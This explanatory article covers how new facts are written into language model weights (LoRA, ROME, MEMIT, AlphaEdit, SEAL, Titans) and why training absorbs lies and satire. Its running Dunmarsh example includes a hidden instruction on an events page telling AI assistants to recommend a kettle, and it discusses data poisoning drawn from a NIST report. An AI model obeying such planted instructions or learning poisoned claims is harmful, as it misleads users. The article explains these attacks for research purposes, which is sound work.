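# Learning new information into a language model's weights, and resisting lies, satire and prompt injection

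## Weights, context and four kinds of incoming text

Continual learning means repeatedly updating a large language model on material that arrives over time, while preserving what it learned earlier. Most chatbots don't do this. Once a company releases a model, its internal numbers, or weights, stay frozen, as the online publication Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, and a chatbot that seems to remember a user is looking up notes in a separate database. Providers update the model itself centrally, every few weeks or months, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026).

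Faster updates would help an assistant for a public administration, for example, keep up with changing rules and responsibilities. Research on updating models has long centred on catastrophic forgetting, the damage that training on new material does to older knowledge. Another obstacle is that some of the new material will be false, or a joke, or an attack. In 2016, a chatbot that learned from its users went wrong within a day (Metales and Grabenheinrich, 2026, *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*). Whether a model can keep absorbing news without also absorbing lies, satire, fiction and planted instructions depends on how it stores information.

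### Tokens, weights and the loss

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For example, "jumps" might become "jump" and "s" (*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, 2025). Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying the probabilities of each successive token in a text gives the probability of the whole text (*Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*, 2026). These probabilities are determined by the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit of the network influences the next. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. GPT-3, a 2020 model, has 175 billion weights.

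Training needs a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. The usual one is the next-token loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for all the weights, T for the number of tokens, x_t for the token at position t and x_{<t} for everything before it. Dividing by T gives the average negative log-likelihood per token, which researchers also call surprise. Some texts leave out this division.

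Suppose the mayor of an invented town, Dunmarsh, is Joan Pell. After the words "The mayor of Dunmarsh is", a model gives "Pell" a probability of 0.9 and "Okoro" a probability of 0.001 (for simplicity, each name is one token). The loss on the name is −ln 0.9, or about 0.1, if the text continues with "Pell", and −ln 0.001, or about 6.9, if it continues with "Okoro".

Training lowers the loss by small gradient steps:

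$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

The gradient measures how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each weight, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. The effect is easiest to see at the model's output, where the softmax function converts each token a's raw score z_a into a probability p(a). For a single position, the derivative of the loss with respect to z_a is p(a) − 1 if a is the token in the training text, and p(a) for any other token. So a sentence that names Okoro pushes Okoro's score up by 0.999 and Pell's down by 0.9, while all the other tokens share the remaining 0.099 of downward push. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) shows more generally that the step raises the probability of whatever token the dataset contains, and the other tokens' probabilities fall because the total must be 1. The formula doesn't depend on whether the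 sentence is true, so a sentence naming anybody else who started at 0.001 would push that name's score up by the same amount.

A gradient step can alter every weight, but it need not. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. If W₀ is a weight matrix with d rows and k columns, the adapted matrix is

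$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is much smaller than d or k. B starts at zero, so that the adapter changes nothing at first, and gradient steps on the same loss then alter only A and B. The saving is large. A square matrix of GPT-3's width, 12,288, holds about 151 million numbers, and a rank-4 adapter for it holds 98,304. Applying such adapters to two of the attention matrices in each layer, Hu and colleagues shrank the file that has to be stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. An engineer can keep the adapter separate or merge it by adding BA to W₀. (Fine-tuning, whether of all the weights or of an adapter alone, is only one of several ways to write a fact into a model.)

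### A fact in the prompt and a fact in the weights

A model can also get the same fact from its prompt, without any training. Text in the prompt occupies the context window, the stretch of tokens that the model can read at one time, and reading it leaves the weights unchanged. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt along with the user's question. Parametric learning instead stores the fact by changing the weights. The two methods differ in how long the fact lasts, whether anyone can trace it, how far its effects reach and how easily it can be removed.

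A fact in the weights is available in every later conversation with every user, while a fact in the prompt lasts only as long as the prompt. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, compare weights, external memory and the context window, and judge weights the hardest to update but the most stable in recall, with the context window at the other extreme. But a model can lose many of the facts in its weights when further facts are written into them. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3-4B, a small open model, twenty invented facts one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained a fresh LoRA adapter for each fact and merged it into the weights before starting the next. The final model answered only 1% of the questions about the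 first nineteen facts correctly when every fact was trained as a bare repeated statement, and 46% when each was trained on 24 varied examples.

The clearest advantage of putting information in the prompt is that it is easier to trace. Anyone can read a prompt and find the sentence that an answer may rest on, along with the page it came from. A network spreads what it has learned over many weights, which don't record which document each piece came from. Researchers can sometimes find the layers that matter most for a factual prediction, according to the survey *Bring Your Own Knowledge* (Wang, Stoll and colleagues, 2025). Finding those layers doesn't identify the source document. The survey also lists a lack of precise control among the main weaknesses of continual learning, compared with retrieval and with methods that edit a single fact.

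A fact in the weights is available in more conversations, but a model can often draw more inferences from a fact in its prompt. O'Neill and colleagues used performance with the fact in the prompt as their upper bound. Graded leniently, the original model answered 4% of the questions about invented facts without help and 91% with the fact in its prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model of 2024, descriptions of fictional celebrities. For some of the celebrities, the training sentences always put the name before the description, and the test gave the description and asked for the name. The model scored near zero on these reversals after training, but near the maximum with the same sentences in its prompt.

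That gap is not a law of nature. In a richer dataset, where each fact belonged to a coherent web of categories and properties, ordinary fine-tuning did better than chance on reversals. Lampinen and colleagues also had a model write out rephrasings, reversals and further inferences, and then trained on those too, which brought fine-tuning level with the prompt in many tests and sometimes past it.

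Removing a fact from the weights can be nearly as simple as deleting a line from a prompt if the fact sits alone in its own adapter, because subtracting BA then restores W₀ exactly. Once other updates have followed, subtraction no longer returns the model to the state it would have reached without the fact, because training computed those updates with the fact in place. A model's failure to answer questions about a fact also doesn't prove that the fact is gone. O'Neill and colleagues found 54 cases in which the final model failed every question about an earlier fact. In the median case, the fact's statement still had 69% of the rise in log-probability that training had given it.

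Hou and colleagues argue for writing to the weights because context has a hard limit on length, and models attend unevenly to long prompts even within that limit. Summarizing old material to make room can also lose the reasons behind it. Keeping facts outside the weights doesn't settle which sources to trust, since a falsehood in a document store misleads the model whenever a search retrieves it. The difference from storing the falsehood in the weights is that someone can still find the document and delete it.

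### Four texts about a new mayor

Dunmarsh holds an election, and Martin Okoro replaces Joan Pell. A model that updates its own weights then meets four texts.

The regional newspaper reports that Okoro won and took office on 4 May. An ideal learner believes the report and learns that Okoro is mayor from that date. It also keeps the fact that Pell was mayor, now with an end date, because "Joan Pell was mayor before Okoro" is still true.

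Someone posts that Helen Frist won the mayoral election, knowing that she lost. The learner should not treat Frist as mayor. It may still learn that the claim is circulating, which would help it answer a resident who asks about the post.

Suppose a satirical website reports that voters have elected the pothole in Mill Street because it has stayed in place longer than any councillor. The model should learn that the article exists, that it is satire, and that it mocks the state of the roads. Discarding the article would be safe, but the model might then not understand people who refer to the joke.

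The last text is an events page that gives the time of the new mayor's public reception. It also contains an instruction, in white letters on a white background, for AI assistants to recommend a certain brand of kettle. If the page is otherwise reliable, the learner can accept the time it gives for the reception. The learner should also register that the page contained the instruction, but should not acquire any tendency to recommend the kettle.

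Except for the newspaper report and the reception time, the model should learn that the text was published or sent, not that its content is true. For example, it should learn that a website published a joke about a pothole, not that the mayor is a pothole. The next-token loss does not distinguish between these, because it falls whenever the model predicts the words better, whether the model has tied them to their source or changed its general answer about Dunmarsh.

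### Intent, assertion and command

Philosophers have no agreed definition of lying, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives a traditional one. To lie is to make a statement that one believes false to another person, intending that person to believe it. By this definition, a lie can be true. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by naming a hiding place at random, and the man they want happens to be there. The prisoner has lied, even though his statement was true. A reporter who misreads the count and names Frist in good faith has made an error rather than lied. The reporter's good faith makes no difference to the weights, since the same sentence produces the same gradient, but it matters for prediction because an honest newspaper, unlike a liar, corrects its errors.

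Satire makes false statements to mock something, and its author expects readers to see through them. Fiction also makes statements that its author does not present as true, but it usually does not mock anything. Neither is lying as long as the author does not intend readers to believe the statements. But the label depends on the intent behind each publication, so a person who copies the pothole article's invented quotations into a news post, hoping that readers will believe them, is lying.

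Data poisoning and prompt injection are terms from computer security, which classifies texts by what an attacker does with them. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describe data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls part of the training data. The attacker wants to change what the trained model says or does, and the planted text may be false, true but selective, or not a statement at all. Prompt injection works because a model receives trusted instructions and untrusted material as one run of text. The attacker puts a command in the untrusted material and relies on the model to obey it. In the indirect form, which the kettle page illustrates, the attacker controls something the model reads but never talks to the model. Vassilev and colleagues note that this can lead a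 model to recommend fraudulent products.

| Text | What its author intends | Does it assert its content? | Does it inform or command? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | To tell readers something the author believes | Yes | Informs, wrongly |
| Lie | To make readers believe what the author thinks false | Yes | Claims to inform |
| Satire | To mock a target, with readers aware of the pretence | No | Comments on its target |
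| Fiction | To tell a story | No | Neither, taken literally |
| Data poisoning | To change a model that trains on the text | Sometimes | Either |
| Prompt injection | To make a model that reads the text obey it | Not in the injected part | Commands |

The categories overlap. The post about Frist is also data poisoning if its author puts it where a training crawler will collect it. Under the traditional definition of lying, nobody can lie to a robot, but a poisoner who aims to deceive the model's future users is lying to them through the model. A command is neither true nor false, so a fact-checker that correctly rates every statement on the kettle page can still let the instruction through.

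### Two demands on the learner

The newspaper report and the post about Frist both contradict what the weights hold, which is that Pell is mayor. A learner that follows the news and resists lies has to accept the report and reject the post. Metales and Grabenheinrich call a true claim like the one in the report a legitimate update. Either demand is trivial to meet alone. A model that rejects everything that contradicts its training will never believe the lie about Frist, but it will also keep naming Pell as mayor forever.

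Metales and Grabenheinrich found that a model's old weights give little help in telling lies from legitimate updates. They scored each incoming claim by how much less probable it was under the original model than the model's own answer. They then measured the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen true claim, with 0.5 being no better than chance. Across three small models, the AUC was 0.78 to 0.83 when lies about known facts were compared with true facts about people unknown to the model, but 0.53 when they were compared with legitimate updates. A result near 0.5 is unsurprising, since the lies and the updates concerned the same kind of known fact. Real lies might sometimes be cruder than real news, but an attacker can choose a plausible lie, and true news, such as an election result, can be implausible.

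Some facts help the model judge claims that contradict them. A person's birthplace cannot change, so a claim that contradicts a well-documented birthplace is probably wrong, or else corrects an old mistake. But mayors change every few years. If the model knows only that Pell was mayor when training ended, Okoro and Frist seem equally possible as the current mayor, and the model has to judge between them by who published each text and what other evidence supports it.

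## Methods for writing new facts into weights

Developers can use several methods of parametric learning to teach a model that Martin Okoro is mayor of Dunmarsh. The methods differ in how much text they need, how many weights they change and how they protect older knowledge, but none includes a step for checking whether the new text is true.

### Why new facts damage old ones

Catastrophic forgetting follows from the way a gradient step works. Let L_new be the loss on the new text and L_old the loss on an older text that the model predicts well. A small step on the new text alone changes the old loss by approximately

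$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}\cdot\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the dot product is positive and the step lowers the old loss too. If they conflict, the old loss rises, and further training doesn't correct it because the old text is no longer in the training data. Some conflict is hard to avoid when many facts share the same weights. Researchers first saw this forgetting in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer reports some evidence that larger language models may forget more than smaller ones.

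A developer can keep old text in the training mix, so that its gradient also contributes to the update. Alternatively, the developer can restrict the update by penalizing harmful changes or freezing most of the weights.

| Method | What triggers an update | Which weights change | What limits forgetting | What the method measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | A new batch of documents | Usually all | Old text in the mix, penalties or frozen parts | How well the model predicts the text |
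| Fine-tuning on restatements | A developer picks a fact | All, or an adapter | Varied wording, sometimes a frozen copy of the model as a guide | How well the model predicts the restatements |
| Locate-and-edit (ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit) | A developer submits a fact | A matrix in one or several layers | A constraint based on a sample of existing facts | Whether the model gives the new answer |
| Replay chosen by surprise (SuRe) | A new batch of documents | Those that the accompanying training changes | Repetition of surprising earlier texts | How improbable each text is |
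| Self-written data (SEAL) | A new passage | An adapter | Nothing specific to the method | Whether the model can then answer questions about the passage |
| Test-time training (Titans, Hope) | Text that a memory module handles badly | The memory module, or blocks that change at different speeds | A frozen core, or slow-changing blocks | The module's error |

### Continued pretraining and replay

Continued pretraining applies the ordinary next-token loss to new documents. This loss does not distinguish between lasting, outdated and new facts. Wang and colleagues describe benchmarks that sort facts into three groups: those that never change, which a model should keep; those that have gone out of date, which it should drop; and those that are new, which it should acquire. In Dunmarsh, examples might be the town's location, Pell's position as mayor and Okoro's election, respectively.

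The survey also covers ways to limit the damage. Some developers penalize changes to the neurons and attention heads that matter most for general knowledge, while others freeze the existing network and add new layers for each new domain. Another method trains a second model to set each token's weight in the loss so that the main model adapts faster, but a false name can still receive a high weight.

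Falling loss doesn't prove that the model has learned the facts. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) warns that the drop may reflect familiar patterns in the text, and that a model can learn a new fact and then lose it as training continues. The paper proposes questioning the model after every pass through the data instead of only at the end.

Replay is the simplest protection against forgetting. The developer stores some earlier texts and mixes them into later training. Storage and computing time limit how many texts can be repeated, so the developer needs a way to choose them. SuRe, short for surprise-driven replay, ranks texts by how badly the model predicts them and keeps the highest-ranked. This makes sense for a stream of honest text, since texts the model already predicts well need less repetition. But a lie that contradicts the model's training can also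 rank high, and if it has entered the stream, SuRe may select it for repetition.

### What a single write creates

A widely known fact appears in a pretraining corpus in many different wordings. A local election result might appear in one. Fine-tuning on restatements makes up the difference artificially: a language model writes paraphrases, questions and answers about the fact, and the developer trains on those. (Synthetic document finetuning extends this to whole documents that presuppose the claim.)

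O'Neill (2026), in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, measured what the variety adds. The paper, posted in July 2026, is the first version of the Qwen3-4B study described earlier. It uses 247 one-sentence facts about invented things. Most contradict what a reader would assume. For example, the metal Zorvathine melts when it cools.

Each fact comes with five types of questions. Recall questions ask for the property itself, and paraphrase questions ask for it in different words. Application questions require using the fact in one step, such as working out how to liquefy a solid sample. Composition questions also require outside knowledge. For example, whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen depends on how cold liquid nitrogen is. Counterfactual questions make the model choose between the new fact and its usual assumption, in this case whether cooling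 makes the solid metal melt or freeze. Depending on the question type, the original model's accuracy was 1% to 7% without the fact in its prompt and 75% to 99% with it.

A model can state a fact correctly without answering the question, for example by responding to the container question only that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C. O'Neill therefore had a judge model grade every answer twice. The strict grade requires the conclusion (no, the container would melt), while the lenient grade also accepts a fact that implies it. Lenient accuracy minus strict accuracy measures how often the model recites a relevant fact without drawing the conclusion.

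After training on the bare statement, the model could recite the fact but used it poorly. It answered 97% of recall questions correctly after 24 gradient steps, but its accuracy on counterfactual questions stayed between 21% and 23% through 192 steps. Training on a broader set of 24 paraphrases, questions, worked implications and contrasts with the usual assumption raised counterfactual accuracy to between 45% and 50%. It also raised accuracy on composition questions from about 40% to 60%, still well below the 83% the model reached with the fact in its prompt. Recall was 88% after 96 steps, somewhat lower than with bare-statement training, and O'Neill has no explanation for the difference.

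A smaller experiment with 32 facts suggests that, for facts of this kind, varied wording is enough to get most of the benefit without worked implications. Training on bare statements left a gap of 27.4 percentage points between reciting a fact and using it. Training on 24 different recall and paraphrase prompts cut the gap to 5.4 points, although none of the prompts contained a conclusion drawn from the fact. Training on examples that showed the fact in use scored 8.7 points lower than training on the varied restatements.

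O'Neill also tested context distillation, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that has the fact in its prompt. Let s be the fact, x a question and y the answer, and let p₀ be the original model. Training lowers

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid s,x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

where the KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The student never sees s, so it can only match the teacher by storing something about the fact in its weights. In a comparison on 40 facts, strict accuracy was 61% after bare-statement training and 71% to 72% after training on varied examples or on answers the teacher had written. It reached 77% to 78% when the student wrote the answers and the teacher supplied the target probabilities. A reinforcement-learning variant failed because the original model never gave the right answers to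 the counterfactual questions, which left almost nothing to reward.

The gap also appeared in the larger Qwen3-8B, and in Qwen3-4B when O'Neill trained all the weights instead of an adapter. But a model that can only recite a fact may still learn to use it. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), a model memorized associations with a meaningless token in place of a question, then was trained briefly on real questions. The paper reports that a single memorized fact paired with one meaningful prompt can be enough for the model to generalize. The second phase supplies a link between fact and question that training on bare statements leaves out.

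### What survives later writes

When O'Neill extended the sequence from twenty facts to a hundred, retention with varied examples fell from 46% after twenty facts and had levelled off at 25% to 28% by the hundredth. On another set of invented facts, in the revised version of the study, retention after twenty writes was again much higher with varied examples (36.8%) than with bare statements (2.9%).

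These comparisons use the same method to write both the early facts and the later ones, so they can't separate the effects of the two choices. To separate them, O'Neill stored 24 facts with one method, then made ten more writes with either the same method or the other one. O'Neill scored only the questions that the model had answered correctly just after storage.

| How the model learned the earlier fact | Retention after bare-statement writes | Retention after varied writes |
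|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The method used for the earlier fact made no detectable difference, so careful training on the report about Okoro wouldn't protect what the model learned from it if the model were then trained carelessly on something else.

Part of the damage may be more general. Even with the relevant fact in its prompt, the model scored 45.5 points lower after a stream of bare statements than after a stream of varied examples. The revised version adds that 24 steps on one repeated sentence move the weights further than 24 steps spread over varied examples. Smaller changes to the weights, rather than broader data, could therefore explain some of the better retention.

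O'Neill argues that forgotten facts remain in the weights but that questions no longer retrieve them. After bare-statement training, 70% of the wrong answers about forgotten facts contained the most recently written fact. The revised version makes a weaker claim, that nearly the same share (225 of 327 answers) contained some later fact. The forgotten statements also kept 57% to 67% of their added log-probability, even after a correction for general drift. When O'Neill put a forgotten fact from the varied training back in the prompt, the model answered 77% to 80% of the questions about it.

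The first two findings fit the idea of lost access. The third is weaker evidence about storage, since a model can use a fact in its prompt whether or not its weights hold any trace of it. The log-probability of one sentence also doesn't show that a usable fact can be recovered from the weights. Still, access seems to be a problem even before forgetting begins. In a test of fourteen pairs of facts, the model could use each fact alone but largely failed to combine them, because it couldn't recall them on demand.

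General abilities were easier to protect. Damage to unrelated skills rose with the KL divergence between the updated model and the original (rank correlation 0.83 across twelve training conditions). Distillation from a frozen copy of the original model wrote facts with almost no damage to these skills. Distillation from the updated model, whose errors can pass from one write to the next, did the most damage.

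No intervention reliably kept the earlier facts retrievable. O'Neill predicted how the next update would affect earlier facts by using the dot-product approximation above, with the optimizer's actual weight change instead of the plain gradient step. The predictions correlated at 0.795 with the immediate effect, but at −0.258 with forgetting over the full sequence. Removing the conflicting part of each update improved retention by 1.4 points, which is within the margin of error.

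O'Neill concludes that a fact should stay in the prompt if the model must combine it with others or keep it through many later updates. The experiments cover one small model family and invented facts that mostly clash with common sense. Facts that fit what a model has already learned might last longer.

### Editing individual matrices

With a locate-and-edit method, a developer submits a subject (Dunmarsh), a relation (has as its mayor) and a new object (Okoro), and the method calculates a change to a few weight matrices without training on documents.

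In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues looked for which matrices to change by running prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" through GPT-2 XL three times. The first run was normal, and in the second they added noise to the subject. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal state from the first run. Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. The feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, contributed much more at this position than attention, which moves information between tokens.

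Each feed-forward layer multiplies an internal vector k by a matrix W. Meng and colleagues treat k as a key that identifies the subject and Wk as the value the layer retrieves. Their editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), has three steps.

1. It runs the word "Dunmarsh" through the model after various short random texts and averages the resulting keys into k\*.
2. It searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Okoro". A second term in the search keeps the model's continuations of "Dunmarsh is a" close to what they were, so that the town doesn't turn into something else.
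3. It changes W in one middle layer so that k\* retrieves v\*:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The matrix C summarizes the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new matrix by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output shifts by

$$(v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

The fraction is small for a subject whose key has little in common with Dunmarsh's, but a neighbouring town with a similar key could receive more of the change toward Okoro.

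In a test on 10,000 records, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did almost as well on the exact statement but scored only 47.2% on paraphrases. It is less certain that the edit works because of its location, since according to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), the place where a fact seems to be stored is not necessarily the best place to edit it.

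That paper also notes that every statement ROME has to install in CounterFact, a standard benchmark for editing, is false. This ensures that the model can't have learned the answer in pretraining, so any success must come from the edit. But a method with a perfect score has therefore installed only falsehoods. ROME does the same calculation whether it makes Frist or Okoro the mayor.

MEMIT extends the method to many facts at once by spreading the change over several layers. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports editing sets of facts a hundred times larger than other methods could handle. Each edit still works in only one direction, so a developer has to enter "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" separately from "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook". Making edits one after another also does cumulative damage. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested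 both methods this way on the model GPT-J and found that each increasingly disturbed other facts, though with MEMIT the model forgot just over a third as many earlier edits as with the other method.

AlphaEdit tries to rule out the damage mathematically. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀. They then build a projection matrix P that removes from any proposed change Δ the part that would act on those keys. Since ΔPK₀ = 0,

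$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

and the layer's output for the sampled facts stays the same. A further term in the calculation protects facts from earlier edits. The guarantee is approximate in practice, because few directions in the key space are completely unused, and Fang and colleagues treat nearly unused ones as free.

After 2,000 edits on CounterFact, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. AlphaEdit still lowered the model's score on neighbouring subjects, which the edits should not have affected, from 89.5% to 67.9%.

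Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the results at 2,000 edits and then tested larger numbers of edits. At 5,000 edits, all four models they tested preferred the new answer in only 48% to 49% of cases, which is about chance. By 10,000 edits, Llama 3 8B's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, had fallen from above 0.8 to below 0.1, but GPT-J had recovered to 97.8% on the edited facts. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether an evaluation error partly explains the shared collapse and GPT-J's recovery. They also found that edited models often wrote incoherent text even when the probability scores were good, and couldn't tell whether the editing or the published code was the cause. The method largely failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, whose layers have a different structure.

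Plain training may work better than editing methods for very long streams of updates. O'Neill cites a benchmark with about 100,000 updates in which continual fine-tuning with merged adapters outperformed the editing methods tested.

### Training data that the model writes itself

SEAL (self-adapting language models) lets the model choose the format of its training data, which developers chose in the experiments with restatements. Given a new passage, the model writes its own training text, such as a list of implications. A program trains an adapter on this text and tests whether the updated model can answer questions about the passage without seeing it. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to write the kinds of training text that led to good answers.

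The test rewards notes that help the model learn what the passage says. If the passage falsely names Frist as mayor, the expected answer is still Frist, so better notes would make the model more likely to learn the lie. An instruction hidden in the passage could also affect the notes the model writes for its own training.

### Updating weights while reading

Test-time training changes weights while the model is in use. Google's Titans design, first published in December 2024, keeps the core model frozen and adds a small memory network. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?*, a LessWrong essay, explains that as the model reads, the memory network tries to map keys derived from the text to matching values. A large error produces a large gradient, and the network adjusts its weights slightly to reduce the error. Titans' designers call this error "surprise", but it is not the negative log-likelihood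 of the text. Momentum carries the effect of a surprising passage forward, and a decay term gradually clears old material. Before reading the next segment, the model retrieves related material from the memory and places it in front of the text.

A later Google design, Hope, replaces the single memory with blocks that change at different speeds. The fast blocks take in new material, some of which can pass to the slower ones. In one experiment, researchers added such blocks to a pretrained Llama 3 model and had it learn two rarely documented languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. The standard model lost much of the first language when it learned the second, while the version with three levels of memory did nearly as well as when it learned only one language.

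A lie can cause a large error as easily as news can, so neither design separates Okoro from Frist. The harm from a lie would depend on how long the operator keeps the memory and how many users share it. Separate memories for each user would contain the damage, but according to the essay, they also make a model more expensive to run, because companies save money by serving many users with the same weights. The largest Titans model in the experiments had 760 million weights, far fewer than GPT-3.

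### How near is useful continual learning?

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, argued in June 2025 that the lack of continual learning was a major obstacle to general-purpose AI, and that researchers wouldn't solve it within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed on Patel's podcast some months later. Meanwhile, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that the company had some evidence that the problem was easier than it looked. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Transformer, which recounts the exchange, reports that the remarks left others wondering what Anthropic knew.

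The public evidence since then mostly favours Patel's side, at least for weight updates. O'Neill's July 2026 study found no way to keep earlier facts reachable. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested systems on news events, changes to software interfaces and users' changing personal histories. The systems had to replace outdated beliefs, combine new facts with old ones and recognize what they didn't know. Training-based and retrieval-based methods both failed systematically. Hope's results are more encouraging, but the experiments are small. None of this rules out better unpublished methods at the large companies, and Douglas's deadline is the end of the year.

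Products have relied on other techniques. Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers adapt Gemini models with LoRA, which handles small updates but not large changes in skill. Assistants summarize conversations into user profiles and load those profiles into later prompts. Coding agents read project files, often named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, at the start of every session. If an agent finds that a program's tests fail unless a certain database is running, it can add a note to the project file, and the next session will read it.

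Some people already count this as continual learning, because experience lastingly changes the agent's behaviour even though its weights stay the same. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning without a special solution. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks AI could transform society even if the problem stays unsolved. If either is right, Patel could be overestimating how much weights hold AI back, even if he is right about them.

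The case against relying on files is that a prompt has limited room and a search may miss the right note. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* adds that a model reading notes may only recombine ideas it already has, whereas training could form new ones. One reader's comment on the essay raises Patel's complaint that an AI worker is like an intern on a permanent first day, since much of what an employee learns about how an organization works is hard to write down. Another comment suggests that the main shortage is data, because books and documents seldom show someone failing, getting feedback and improving. Models therefore have few examples of learning on the job to imitate.

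O'Neill's results support using files for individual facts, such as who is mayor of Dunmarsh. The argument for changing weights is stronger for skills and tacit knowledge, but O'Neill didn't test whether skills survive later updates better than facts do.

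## Why training absorbs false statements

Training on the sentence "The mayor of Dunmarsh is Frist" makes a model more likely to give the false name, just as training on the newspaper report makes it more likely to answer Okoro. Yet language models answer many questions correctly after training on web pages full of mistakes. This is partly because true reports agree with one another and mistakes tend not to, although lies can also agree with one another.

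### What the gradient responds to

The push that a training sentence gives to a name, described earlier, follows from the form of the loss. If y is the token in the training text and z_a is token a's raw score, the loss at that position is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y) = -z_y + \log\sum_b e^{z_b}$$

The first term adds −1 to the derivative with respect to y's score only, and the second adds p(a) to the derivative with respect to each token a's score. A gradient step therefore raises y's score in proportion to 1 − p(y).

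Suppose for simplicity that only two names are possible, and that each step changes their scores directly with a learning rate of 1. (A real step changes the weights, which then change the scores.) The table shows the results for the name "Frist" from two starting points.

| Probability of "Frist" at the start | Loss | Derivative for its score | Probability after one step | Probability after four steps |
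|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.91 | −0.999 | 0.007 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.5 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

Training pushes the improbable name about twice as strongly as the other one. One step makes the improbable name seven times more probable, though still very unlikely, and after four steps it is the more likely of the two.

The chain rule carries this push back to the weights:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = \sum_a \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_a}\,\nabla_\theta z_a$$

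The training loss has no term for truth. Whether a statement is true can affect training only indirectly, because the model's probabilities depend on what it read earlier and its scores depend on weights it also uses for other facts.

### Why true answers often win

A model trained repeatedly on one sentence will usually learn to repeat it. But in pretraining, or in a long stream of news, it trains on many texts about the same subject, and their gradients add up. If a fraction q(a) of the texts continue with token a, and the model gives that token probability p(a), the average derivative of the loss with respect to the token's score is p(a) − q(a). This is zero only when p(a) equals q(a), so ideal training reproduces the proportions in the text.

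If six texts name Okoro and four name Frist, the model should learn to give them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A chatbot that always picks the most likely name will then answer "Okoro" every time. That answer is correct, but the chatbot gives it because more of the texts contain it. If the numbers were reversed, it would answer "Frist" every time.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tests whether a model favours correct answers when wrong ones are equally common in its training data. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15. In one set of training texts the errors were random, so the wrong solution might end in 2x + 11. In another, all the errors for a given type of problem followed a single false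 rule, such as multiplying only the first term in the bracket, which gives 2x + 5 here.

Researchers usually measure a model's preference by comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer. This makes a model look more truthful than it is when errors can take many forms. Imagine a model that gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and divides the rest equally among twelve wrong answers. Each wrong answer gets about 4%, so the correct one wins every comparison, although the model is no more likely to be right than wrong. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that the error generator could have produced:

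$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct})+\sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

A model that merely reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores 50%.

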